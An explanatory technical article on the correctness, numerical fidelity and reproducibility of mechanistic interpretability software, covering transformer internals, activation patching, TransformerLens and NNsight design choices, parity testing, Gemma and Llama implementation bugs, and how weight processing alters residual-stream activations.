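# Correctness, numerical fidelity and reproducibility of interpretability software

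## What interpretability software does and what it means for it to be right

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Most interpretability software serves mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the explanation in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. This work requires software that records those intermediate numbers and can overwrite some of them, so that the researcher can see what changes. The software is a measuring instrument, and its readings can be wrong in different ways that people tend to lump together as "bugs" or "irreproducibility". Most of the work concerns transformer language models, and understanding most of the errors requires knowing the steps of a transformer's computation.

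### One token through a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is", whose last token is "is", could be given to a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions given in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

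The model's embedding matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "is" and uses it as the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position. Most current models instead encode position inside attention (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

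Each layer then has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Both work on a normalised copy of the stream and add their result to the stream itself. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the MLP step as

$$Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l)),$$

where $Z'_l$ is the stream after the attention block of layer $l$. The normalisation comes in two common forms, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For a toy vector (3, 4), before any learned scale, LayerNorm gives (−1, 1) and RMSNorm gives about (0.85, 1.13).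 "The input to the MLP" can therefore mean (3, 4) or one of these other vectors, depending on which side of the normalisation the software takes its reading. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations to keep the algebra simple, as many interpretability papers do. Working code has to include it, so the equations in a paper and the program behind it already differ at this point.

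In the attention block, information moves between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width, goes through a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A mask excludes later tokens. With weights $a_{i,j}$ from position $i$ to position $j$, the head adds

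$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to the stream at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, $W_V$ produces the value vectors and $W_O$ maps the result back to 4,096 numbers. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "France" and so carry information about France to the position of "is".

The MLP treats each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a longer one, a non-linear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream's width. The entries after the non-linear function are the neuron activations. Many current models add a gating matrix to this step, so there is one more point where the software could take a reading.

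After layer 32 the model normalises the stream one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the logits at the last position determine the next token, because only that position has access to the whole prompt. The logit for "Paris" should be high there.

The blocks only add to the stream, so its final value is the embedding plus every block's output. Ferrando and colleagues use this sum to split a logit into one contribution per component, a method they call direct logit attribution. The final normalisation prevents an exact split because its divisor depends on the whole vector. Analysts restore it by treating the divisor as a constant, a choice in the analysis code that affects the results.

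### Reading and changing activations

Every value in this chain that depends on the input is an activation. For one token, the residual stream alone has 33 states at the layer boundaries (the embedding and the state after each layer), or 135,168 numbers.

Model code normally discards most activations as it runs. A hook is a function that runs when a chosen part of the model computes, and it can copy or replace the value there. The named place where it attaches is a hook point. Caching means running the model once with hooks that store activations for later analysis. The library TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created for interpretability research, has a single command that runs a prompt and returns the logits and the stored activations.

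Overwriting a value is an intervention, and it is how researchers test whether a component matters for a behaviour or merely correlates with it. Ferrando and colleagues write the effect of changing component $c$ on input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde{h}))\big),$$

which compares the model's ordinary output with its output when $\tilde{h}$ replaces the component's value. The comparison is often a difference in logits between two candidate answers, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

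The kinds of intervention differ mainly in what $\tilde{h}$ is. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes three forward passes, one on each of two contrasting prompts and a third that receives the patch. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, moving an MLP output from one run into another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". A patch can put a value from the altered prompt into the clean run, or a clean value into the altered run. The two can give different results, so a paper has to state which it used. Replacing a value with zero or noise also risks pushing the network into states it never reaches on real text.

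Steering adds a fixed vector to the stream at some layer, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, to push the model's behaviour in one direction. The vector $v$ is often a difference between average activations on two kinds of prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to recover these features. Researchers freeze the language model and train the SAE to rewrite an activation vector as a sum $\sum_j a_j f_j$ of feature directions $f_j$ from a large dictionary, with only a few nonzero coefficients $a_j$. Zhang and colleagues note that an SAE can attach to almost any internal value, including the residual stream, the neuron activations and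 the output of either block. Each SAE is meant for the location its training data came from. But residual stream vectors have the same length at every layer, so an SAE applied to the wrong layer will return plausible features without an error message.

### Two ways to build the instrument

For most open models, the standard of comparison is the code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. An instrumented model is a version of a model that exposes its activations. One way to build it is to rewrite the transformer in the tool's own code, with hook points where researchers want them, as TransformerLens originally did. The other is to wrap the original code and intercept values as it runs. NNsight is the best-known tool that does this.

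Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes the tradeoff between rewriting models and wrapping them. A rewrite gives every model the same names and hook points, but someone has to write an adaptation for each new architecture, and the rewrite can introduce small numerical differences from the original. A wrapper keeps the original computation along with its inconsistencies. For example, the list of layers is at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in LLaMA, and an update to Transformers can change what a layer returns. nnterp is a thin layer over NNsight that gives models one set of names. The two designs have been converging. Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps the Hugging Face model and keeps its raw weights by default, and its maintainers have deprecated the older rewritten model class.

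### Four properties

Correctness means that the code computes what its author says it computes. Checking this requires comparing the code with the author's description, which is usually in a paper.

Numerical fidelity is how closely the instrumented model's values match those of the reference implementation on the same input. Anyone can measure it, because the reference is an external standard. A parity test runs both versions and checks that the largest difference at each hook point stays below a stated tolerance. A tolerance of zero is not sensible in every setting, since rounding can make two valid ways of computing the same sum differ in the last digits. The noise floor is the size of the difference that rounding alone produces.

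Computational reproducibility and replicability concern whether other people can get a result again. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code", and replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have obtained. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced when an independent group gets it with the authors' own artifacts (code, data, scripts), and replicated when the group gets it with artifacts it developed entirely by itself.

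These definitions were settled recently, after long inconsistency. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some authors use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, some use "reproduce" for rerunning the original code, and others use "replicate" for that. She traced the last usage to a 2009 machine learning workshop paper by Chris Drummond. ACM adopted it in 2016, following the vocabulary of physical measurement, then swapped the two terms in 2020 after talks with a standards body. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, had preferred ACM's 2016 usage as closer to that of the experimental sciences, but saw a solution in a proposal by Steven Goodman and colleagues to label the kind of reproducibility explicitly.

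| Usage | Rerunning the original code and data | Getting the result independently |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Claerbout's, from the early 1990s | reproducibility | replicability (new software) |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | replicability (new artifacts) |
| National Academies, 2019 | reproducibility | replicability (new data) |
| Goodman and colleagues, 2016 | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility |

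The confusion persists. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies, which is the sense given in the right-hand column.

The difference between new data and new code matters in interpretability. If a second team takes the same model and prompts but writes its own patching code from the paper's description, the study falls short of a replication under ACM's definition, because the prompts are the first team's artifact. It doesn't fit either of the National Academies' terms cleanly, since reproducibility requires the same code and replicability requires new data. A study of the same question on a different model may be closer to what the National Academies call generalizability. The broad sense of replicability is more useful here, meaning that a study reaches the same finding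 with newly written code, new data or a new model. A claim of replication should state which of these changed and what stayed the same. If both teams load the model through the same instrumentation library, for example, a bug in that library will affect both sets of results.

### Cases that separate them

If a notebook pins every library version and fixes every random seed, anyone who runs it should get the published numbers to the last digit. But suppose the paper reports on the residual stream after layer 12, while the code reads it after layer 11. The result is computationally reproducible, and the instrumented model may be faithful, since the value is exactly what the reference implementation would have after layer 11. The result is still incorrect because it comes from a different layer than the paper reports. The National Academies make the general point that an undetected error gives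 the same wrong result each time the code runs.

The slip is easy to make because papers number layers differently. Zhang and colleagues number them so that the embedding enters layer 0, while Ferrando and colleagues start from layer 1, so "the output of layer 12" is the state after thirteen layers in the first convention and after twelve in the second. Generic checks would not find the error. On loading, Dumas's library tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1, that interventions affect the output and that skipping layers preserves causality. A neighbouring layer passes all of these tests, which Dumas describes as sanity checks, not formal guarantees. A replication from the paper's text would read the right layer, but it might not expose the discrepancy, because one layer often changes the stream only a little and the finding could survive. The easiest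 fix is to correct the sentence in the paper, which would make the code correct without changing it.

Suppose an analysis does what its paper describes, but its logit difference changes from 2.3141 to 2.3138 to 2.3144 over three runs. This can happen because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. By a bitwise standard, even the analysis's own author cannot reproduce the result. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases, but their report also allows agreement within an accepted range of variation. An earlier version of the ACM rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), says that differences should stay within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment and should not change the main claims.

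That seems the right test, and claims from the same run can pass or fail it. The claim that patching a head moves the logit difference by about 2.3 is reproducible, but the claim that one head matters more than another is not when their effects differ by 0.0002. Tests of fidelity should allow for the same variation, since a parity test cannot require closer agreement with the reference implementation than the reference implementation has with itself. In the National Academies' comparison with archery, these runs are arrows scattered tightly around the bull's eye, while the wrong-layer notebook's arrows all land in the same off-centre spot.

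In the last case, every activation matches the reference, but the metric computed from the model's output is faulty. nnterp has a helper that tracks the probability of chosen answers by adding up the probabilities of their first tokens. Dumas gives an example with "London" and "Lyon" in which the tracked tokens include "Lon" and "Ly". The rule is documented and the code follows it, but a paper that reported the total as the probability of the model answering London or Lyon would overstate that probability, because "Ly" can begin other words. That paper's code is incorrect by the definition above, since it doesn't compute the quantity the paper reports. Parity tests would not catch the error, as the activations are correct.

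A metric can also match the paper's description exactly and still fail to support the conclusion. For example, an SAE may reconstruct activations with little error, on a faithful model, and others may have got the same result by rerunning and rewriting the code. All four properties then hold, but the author may still be wrong to conclude that the SAE's features explain how the model works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that an SAE's good reconstruction does not establish a complete mechanistic explanation, and that its features need causal tests as well as a plausible meaning.

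## Whether the instrumented model computes what the reference code computes

An instrumented model is only useful if it computes the same function as the model people want to study. A wrapper does this mostly by attaching hooks to the right parts of existing code, whereas a rewrite requires someone to reproduce every step of every supported architecture by hand, and the code usually still runs if a step is missing.

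### Why a rewritten model drifts from the original

According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, common PyTorch implementations make it fairly easy to extract a model's weights and much harder to extract its activations. The developers therefore wrote a single transformer implementation and converted each supported model's weights to fit it. Penzai, a JAX library, takes the same approach. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) describes a generic transformer that can load Gemma, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B and Pythia by arranging the same parts differently for each architecture.

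A released model consists of learned weights, a configuration file, and code that combines them. Several steps of the computation use no weights, such as multiplying the embeddings by a constant or limiting the size of the logits. If a rewrite of the code leaves out one of these steps, all the weights still load without error, and the model will often write passable text.

Settings are another weak point, because TransformerLens code can't read a Hugging Face setting unless someone copies it across by name. *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, TransformerLens' guide for people who add models to the library, lists the settings that commonly need copying. They include Gemma's limits on logits and attention scores, the number that scales its attention scores, and the sliding window that restricts how far back some layers of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma 2 can attend.

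TransformerLens has had to correct some of its model implementations. According to its *Releases*, version 2.8.1 set the correct rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models and added the frequency scaling they need. The rotary base controls how attention measures distance between tokens, so anyone who had studied Llama 3.1 with the earlier setting had studied a model that got those distances wrong. The release notes don't include a figure for the effect on outputs. Version 2.15.1 made another fix to Llama's rotary code. With version 2.9.0, TransformerLens reported that a number of models were "behaving closer to how they behave in Transformers". Around the same time, the developers stopped adding a beginning-of-sequence token by default for Bloom and then Qwen models. The old default had given those models a different input without changing the computation.

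The problem predates interpretability software. *Deep Learning Library Testing*, a 2024 survey, describes model conversions in which the same model's predicted labels differed by up to 72% between deep learning frameworks.

### The recurring causes

The TransformerLens maintainers list the usual causes of mismatch in order of frequency, and errors in the rotary position embedding (RoPE) head the list. RoPE gives attention information about how far apart two tokens are. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates pair $k$ at position $p$ by the angle

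$$p\, b^{-2k/d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the head and $b$ is the base. The dot product of a rotated query with a rotated key then depends on the distance between their positions. Llama 3.1 uses a base of 500,000, while older models use 10,000. In a head of width 128, for two tokens ten positions apart, the pair $k = 1$ should turn by 8.15 radians. With the older base it turns by 8.66 radians, which is off by about 29 degrees. Llama 3.1 also slows down the lowest frequencies to handle long texts, and a rewrite can miss that as well. The symptom is that the logits are wrong everywhere while the queries, keys and values stay close to the reference. This happens because the hook points for queries and keys come before the rotation.

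Another common error involves grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key and value heads, so the code has to copy each key and value head for four consecutive query heads, in the order 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. If it instead repeats the whole set of eight four times, the array has the same shape and the code still runs, but 28 of the 32 query heads get the wrong keys and values. The queries, keys and values again match the reference before the copying, and the attention output is the first value to differ.

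Gemma and T5 multiply the token embeddings by a constant, which in Gemma is the square root of the residual stream's width. For a width of 3,072 that is about 55.4, so a model without this step starts with a residual stream 55 times too small. The first attention block normalises its input, which removes the scale, so its output can match the reference almost exactly while the residual stream is wrong. A tool can also apply the constant twice. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that Gemma's embedding code in Transformers already does the multiplication, so an extra conversion at the hook would repeat it for the recorded value.

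A related error concerns RMSNorm. Gemma 1 to 3 store each learned scale as its difference from 1, so the code has to add the 1 back. The maintainers associate a missing offset in the final normalisation with a residual stream that is off by a constant scale. Gemma 4 does not use this offset, so copying the Gemma 3 setup for it introduces an error.

Gemma 2 also limits the size of its attention scores and of its final logits. *Gemma 2*, Google's report on the models, gives the formula for this soft cap as

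$$z \leftarrow c \tanh(z / c),$$

with $c = 50$ for attention scores and $c = 30$ for the final logits in the 9B and 27B models. Suppose a query gives two tokens attention scores of 60 and 80. The cap brings them to about 41.7 and 46.1, and the softmax gives the lower-scoring token a weight of about 0.012. Without the cap its weight is about two billionths. The maintainers describe the symptom as an attention pattern that collapses onto a single token.

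A missing cap on the final logits is harder to notice from the text a model writes. The cap uses tanh, which preserves order, so the most likely next token stays the same without it. But logits of 20 and 25, which differ by 5, differ by only about 3 after the cap. An analysis that uses logit differences as its metric would therefore overstate this difference by about two thirds.

The smallest recurring error involves epsilon, the constant RMSNorm adds to the mean square before taking the root to avoid dividing by zero. Transformers stores it as `variance_epsilon` for Llama and `eps` for most other models, so code that looks under the wrong name can end up using a default. If the mean square of a vector is 1, using $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$ changes the result by less than five parts in a million, which could pass for rounding error. If the mean square is 0.001, the change is nearly half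 a percent. The list also includes errors in how contributors wire the MLP's gate, and code that assumes bias terms that Llama-style models don't have.

### The parity test, step by step

For a parity test, the tester loads both versions in 32-bit floating point with "eager" attention, the plain implementation that computes the attention weights explicitly. The maintainers warn that the faster attention implementations can mask bugs. The tester also turns off dropout, the random zeroing of values during training, because a dropout layer left on makes two runs differ without any warning. The tester initially turns off weight processing in TransformerLens too, so that any difference must come from the forward pass.

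The tester starts with a single token, then moves to inputs of 5 to 10 tokens and then to longer prompts. For each input, the tester compares the two versions from the bottom up to find the first place where they disagree by more than the tolerance, which is about $10^{-4}$ for logits in 32-bit precision. The Transformers library can return the residual stream at every layer boundary. Entry 0 is the embedding and entry $i+1$ is the stream after block $i$, counting blocks from zero. In many Transformers models the last entry has already passed through the final normalisation, so the last block can look wrong when it is right.

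Once the tester has found the first block that disagrees, they compare the values inside it in order: the normalised input, the queries, keys and values, the attention output and the MLP output. Transformers doesn't return most of these, so the tester has to put hooks on the reference model too, or work out a block's contribution by subtracting one state of the stream from the next. The symptoms above then help locate the fault. For example, if the queries and keys match but the attention output doesn't, the fault is in the head grouping, the rotation or the soft cap.

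If the unprocessed model matches, the tester next checks weight processing, which rewrites the weights to make analysis easier and should not change the predictions. The maintainers advise turning on its switches one at a time: folding the normalisation into the weights, centring the weights that write to the stream, centring the unembedding, and folding the value biases. The fault lies in the first switch that introduces drift. Each trial needs a freshly loaded model, because processing overwrites the weights and a second call repeats the centring. The comparison should also use probabilities, since centring the unembedding deliberately shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

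The maintainers say that most bugs already show up on a single token. The cause at the top of their own list cannot. With one token, the softmax has one score to work with and gives it a weight of 1 whatever that score is, so no error in the attention scores has any effect. The rotation angle at position 0 is also zero for every base. The short script they offer as a quick check compares logits on one beginning-of-sequence token, which means that a model with the wrong rotary base would pass it. How long the test input has to be depends on the error:

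| Error in the instrumented model | Smallest input that can expose it |
|---|---|
| Missing embedding scale, wrong head grouping or missing final soft cap | one token |
| Wrong normalisation epsilon | one token, though the difference may be as small as rounding |
| Wrong rotary base | two tokens |
| Missing attention soft cap | several tokens, with scores large enough for the cap to matter |
| Missing sliding window | a prompt longer than the window, which is 4,096 tokens in Gemma 2 |

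The search for the first disagreement works less well when small differences build up than when one component is clearly wrong. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) compared an image classifier in TensorFlow and CNTK and reports slight differences at the first activation layer that grew with depth. By the last layer, the TensorFlow version chose label 0 and the CNTK version chose label 8. In such a case, the tolerance determines which layer counts as the first disagreement. *Deep Learning Library Testing* similarly argues that CRADLE, a tool that compares layer outputs across frameworks, can flag sound layers and miss faulty ones because an inconsistency in one layer can cause inconsistencies in later ones.

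One remedy is to copy the reference model's own activation into the input of each instrumented block, so that the tester can judge each block separately on a correct input. *An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) describes a similar practice, in which engineers tested each component of a reimplemented model on its own before testing the whole network. The engineers found most of their ordinary logic errors early, often because the code crashed. Misunderstandings of the framework's functions tended to surface later, as lower accuracy in the finished model.

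Mixture-of-experts models need special care because a gate sends each token to a few of many MLPs, and a tiny difference in the gate's scores can select a different MLP. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of around 0.002 in the absolute logit error. In a 32-bit test of an ordinary model, an error of that size would suggest a bug. The maintainers suggest skipping weight processing or using higher precision.

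### From rewriting to wrapping

On 17 April 2026 the TransformerLens project replaced its rewritten model with a wrapper. Larson (2026), the project's primary maintainer since that February, explains the change in *TransformerLens 3.0*. He calls adding new models the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2, because every architecture had to fit into one transformer implementation. He writes that each new architecture took a lot of work, any divergence from the Hugging Face version was "a latent source of bugs", and support lagged behind the models researchers wanted to study.

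The new class, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face model and accesses its modules through an architecture adapter, a Python class that matches them to a small set of standard components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation, blocks) and adds uniformly named hook points to them. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and Larson counts 48 architectures and 9,000 models for version 3.0. A verification suite compares the output of each new adapter with that of the underlying Hugging Face model. The old class will keep working throughout version 3, and the maintainers intend to remove it after that.

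Wrapping reduces the amount of code that can be wrong, but some remains. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires every adapter to define configuration settings, a mapping between components, and conversions that reshape the weights. The maintainers wrote their list of recurring causes for people writing adapters, so wrong rotary settings and head counts are still errors to look for under the new design. Larson is building a tool that drafts adapters using Anthropic's Claude models. If the tool works, the verification suite will matter more, as will the length and variety of its prompts.

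NNsight has wrapped models from the start, so it can open any architecture that Transformers offers, and nnterp adds the uniform names. *reward-lens*, a 2026 library for reward models, which score the quality of answers, also builds on Hugging Face's interface and keeps the details of each model family behind an adapter with ten methods. One stated reason is that the library can then wrap reward models with unusual output layers without altering their weights.

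The case for wrapping is strongest when a researcher wants to make a claim about a particular released model, because a wrapper runs the same computation that others run. But a wrapper can only read values that the original code computes separately. The faster attention implementations never produce the attention weights as a separate array, so nnterp needs the slower eager code to expose them. Even then, it finds them through the name of a variable in the Hugging Face source, and Dumas warns that a new release could break this by renaming the variable. He still listed access to queries, keys, values and the MLP's internal activations as future work. A developer who rewrites the model can put a hook on any of these.

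A rewrite also makes larger changes to a model easier. *Penzai + Treescope* shows a transformer block in which the user has replaced the MLP with a linear approximation. Doing this in a wrapped model means working around code that someone else wrote for another purpose. Uniformity has limits under either design because architectures differ. TransformerBridge doesn't offer the usual separate query, key and value inputs for DeepSeek's recent models, because those models compress keys and values together and there is no clean way to split them.

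The main drawback of wrapping is exposure to upstream changes. Starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned their activations as a plain array instead of a tuple with the array as its first item. Analysis code usually took item 0 of the result. After the change, item 0 was the first prompt in the batch, so a program could continue with one prompt's activations without an error. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's loading checks caught it on the first day. The reference code also changes quickly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 in October 2026, and version 5.6.0 came out that April.

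A rewrite is better protected against such changes because its forward pass stays the same until its own developers edit it, but it misses corrections for the same reason. A researcher using a wrapper can get most of this protection by keeping the same version of Transformers throughout a project. Making a rewrite match the reference code exactly is harder, so wrapping seems the better default for work on released models, with rewriting kept for studies that need access or changes a wrapper can't provide.

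### When the reference is wrong

The Transformers version of a model is often a translation of code that the model's developers wrote in another framework. Google's Gemma is the best-documented case of errors in the translation. In early 2024, Daniel and Michael Han, the brothers who develop the fine-tuning software Unsloth, noticed that training losses for the new model looked wrong. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight problems. Two of them are that users have to include the beginning-of-sequence token and that the technical report has a typo in the marker that ends a turn. The other six concern the computation.

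One fault was in the rotary embedding. The Hugging Face code for Llama and Gemma computed token positions in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only every 32nd whole number between 4,096 and 8,192. Unsloth found that positions 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191 were all rounded to 8,192, so the rotary embedding gave the model no information about the order of those tokens. Keras, another framework, had a similar fault. Hugging Face fixed its code in Transformers 4.38.2.

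Another problem was the MLP's activation function, GELU, which has an exact formula and a common approximation that uses tanh. At an input of 1, the exact value is 0.8413 and the approximate one is 0.8412. Google had trained Gemma with the approximation, but the Hugging Face code used the exact formula. Han (2024) points out in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that the exact formula is still the wrong one for those weights. The embedding scale raises a similar issue. Google's code rounds 55.4256 to 55.5 when it runs in bfloat16, so an implementation that keeps more digits is further from the original.

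A parity test against Transformers would not have found any of these errors. A wrapper inherits them and passes the test. A rewrite that follows Google's code fails it, and the developer might then copy the mistake into the rewrite as a fix. The test would also miss the bfloat16 position error because the recommended version runs in 32-bit precision, where positions are exact. The settings that help a parity test find ordinary bugs can hide errors that occur only in the format a researcher uses for experiments.

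The Hans found the problems by comparing several implementations. A post in the Hugging Face forum thread *Dont download, google scuttled this model* puts the number of implementations at five. An independent implementation can expose a mistake in the reference, and the field loses that check if every tool wraps the same code. Larson's announcement doesn't address this argument for rewriting.

A similar problem arose with Gemma 2 three months later, this time from a deliberate choice. According to Google's report, Google removed the soft cap on attention scores from the Transformers and vLLM versions because it was incompatible with common FlashAttention implementations. In late June 2024, *Hallucinations, misspellings etc. Something seems broken?* (sam-paech, 2024) reported that the 27B model misspelled words, followed instructions poorly and scored badly on benchmarks, while the 9B model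 worked fine. Results improved after a patch to Transformers. Hugging Face then made eager attention, which applies the cap, the default for the 27B model. In *Default to 'eager' attention implementation*, lysandre blamed most of the trouble on the faster attention code being on by default. llama.cpp, a separate program for running models, also lacked the caps until abetlen (2024) added them in *Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2*.

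Users saw little wrong with the 9B model even though it lacked the cap it should have shared with the 27B model, so good output is weak evidence that an implementation is correct.

Later errors affected models other than Gemma. A Transformers patch in *Llama 3.1* (Gante, 31 July 2024) fixed a function that calculated the adjusted rotary frequencies for Llama 3.1 but returned the unadjusted ones. The patch alone doesn't show whether any released version had the fault. In 2026, *Release v5.6.0* of Transformers corrected the rotary scaling for still images in Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text.

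Comparing more implementations helps only if their errors are independent. The release notes for Unsloth's *v0.1.36 beta* claim that bugs in training Gemma 4 affected every package, producing losses of 300 to 400 instead of the expected 10 to 15. This is a vendor's claim about training, not about the forward pass that interpretability tools read. But if it is right, no comparison between packages would have found the fault, and the clue was the implausible loss. Average loss on ordinary text is a quick check for interpretability work too, although it will miss errors as small as the one in GELU.

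A parity test shows that two programs agree for the inputs, number format and attention code that the tester tried. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. A study of Gemma 2 27B that matched the default Transformers code in the last days of June 2024 would describe the model many people were running that week. But that code omitted the cap on attention logits that Google had used in training, so the study's findings about attention might not hold for the model as Google trained it.

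## Models with identical predictions and different activations

A parity test that compares activations can fail even when both programs are correct. Suppose the residual stream has only three entries and equals (3, 1, 2) at some position. In a second version of the same model it equals (1, −1, 0), which is the first vector minus its mean of 2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, 0.816, so both models get (1.22, −1.22, 0). Every later computation starts from that vector, so the two models give the same next-token probabilities. But the two residual vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.38, and their lengths are 3.74 and 1.41.

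TransformerLens, by design, can change a model's activations while preserving its predictions. Before version 3.0, its standard loading call applied weight processing unless the user switched it off. For models with LayerNorm, this processing makes the residual stream differ from the reference implementation's at every layer. Anyone who uses a probe, a steering vector or an SAE needs to know which version of the activations it came from.

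### How the rewriting works

TransformerLens' *Further Comments* gives the derivations. Take a vector $x$ with $n$ entries and mean $\bar{x}$, and write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of ones. LayerNorm first computes

$$u = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries. It then multiplies $u$ by a learned scale $w$, entry by entry, and adds a learned offset $b$. The next operation is always a linear layer with a weight matrix $W$ and a bias $B$, so the two together compute

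$$(u \odot w + b)\,W + B \;=\; u\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + \big(bW + B\big).$$

The brackets on the right contain only weights, so the software can compute them once, on loading, and store them in place of $W$ and $B$. This step, called folding, leaves a normalisation that only subtracts and divides. The software folds every matrix that takes its input from the residual stream, including the unembedding. Some models, such as GPT-Neo, have no biases for their queries, keys and values, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module first creates zero biases to hold the $bW$ term.

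Because the entries of $u$ sum to zero, adding the same number to every entry in a column of the folded matrix doesn't change the product. With the $u$ of the example, the columns (5, 1, 3) and (2, −2, 0) both give 4.90. TransformerLens uses this to simplify the matrix further by subtracting each column's mean.

The step that changes the residual stream is centring the weights that write to it, which are the token and position embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. If a block adds $y = hW_{\mathrm{out}} + b_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream, subtracting the row mean from each row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ and the mean from $b_{\mathrm{out}}$ changes the output to $y - \bar{y}\mathbf{1}$. The embeddings also have mean zero after centring, so the first block receives the original stream minus its mean. Its LayerNorm produces the same $u$ as before, and the block adds its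 original output minus that output's mean. The same argument applies to each later block, so at every layer the centred model's stream is the original stream minus its mean.

Centring the unembedding works at the other end of the model. The software subtracts from each row of the unembedding matrix its mean over the vocabulary, and does the same for any bias, so the logits at each position average zero. If the average was $c$, every logit falls by $c$, and the softmax gives

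$$\frac{e^{z_t - c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s - c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{-c}\sum_s e^{z_s}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

Subtracting the average from logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities remain 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. However, the size of the shift, $c$, depends on the input. Suppose a patch raises the first logit from 2 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. The average rises from 1 to 2, so the centred logit rises from 1 to 3. The patch therefore raises the logit by 3 in the original model and by 2 in the centred one. The difference between two tokens' logits at the same position is the same in both models.

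The remaining default step concerns the value bias, a constant that some models add to each attention head's value vectors. A head averages these vectors with weights that sum to 1, so the average leaves the constant unchanged, whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens sets the value biases to zero and adds their total effect to the attention block's output bias.

These steps change different activations:

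| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding the normalisation | output of each normalisation layer | residual stream, queries, keys, values, neuron activations |
| Centring the writing weights | embeddings, block outputs, residual stream | everything computed after a LayerNorm, up to the block's output |
| Centring the unembedding | logits | all earlier activations, and the probabilities |
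| Folding the value biases | value vectors, each head's separate output | output of the whole attention block |
| Refactoring the attention matrices (off by default) | queries, keys, values | attention scores |

The choice of convention therefore does not affect an SAE or probe on the neuron activations, or an analysis of attention patterns, apart from rounding. It matters mostly in the residual stream, where much of the work on SAEs and steering is done.

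### Where the rewriting is not exact

Centring the residual stream leaves predictions unchanged under LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so centring changes its output. It divides (3, 1, 2) by 2.16 to give (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), but turns the centred version, (1, −1, 0), into (1.22, −1.22, 0). The next matrix receives different numbers, and the predictions change. In an RMSNorm model such as Llama, the mean carries information like any other part of the stream, and removing it damages the model.

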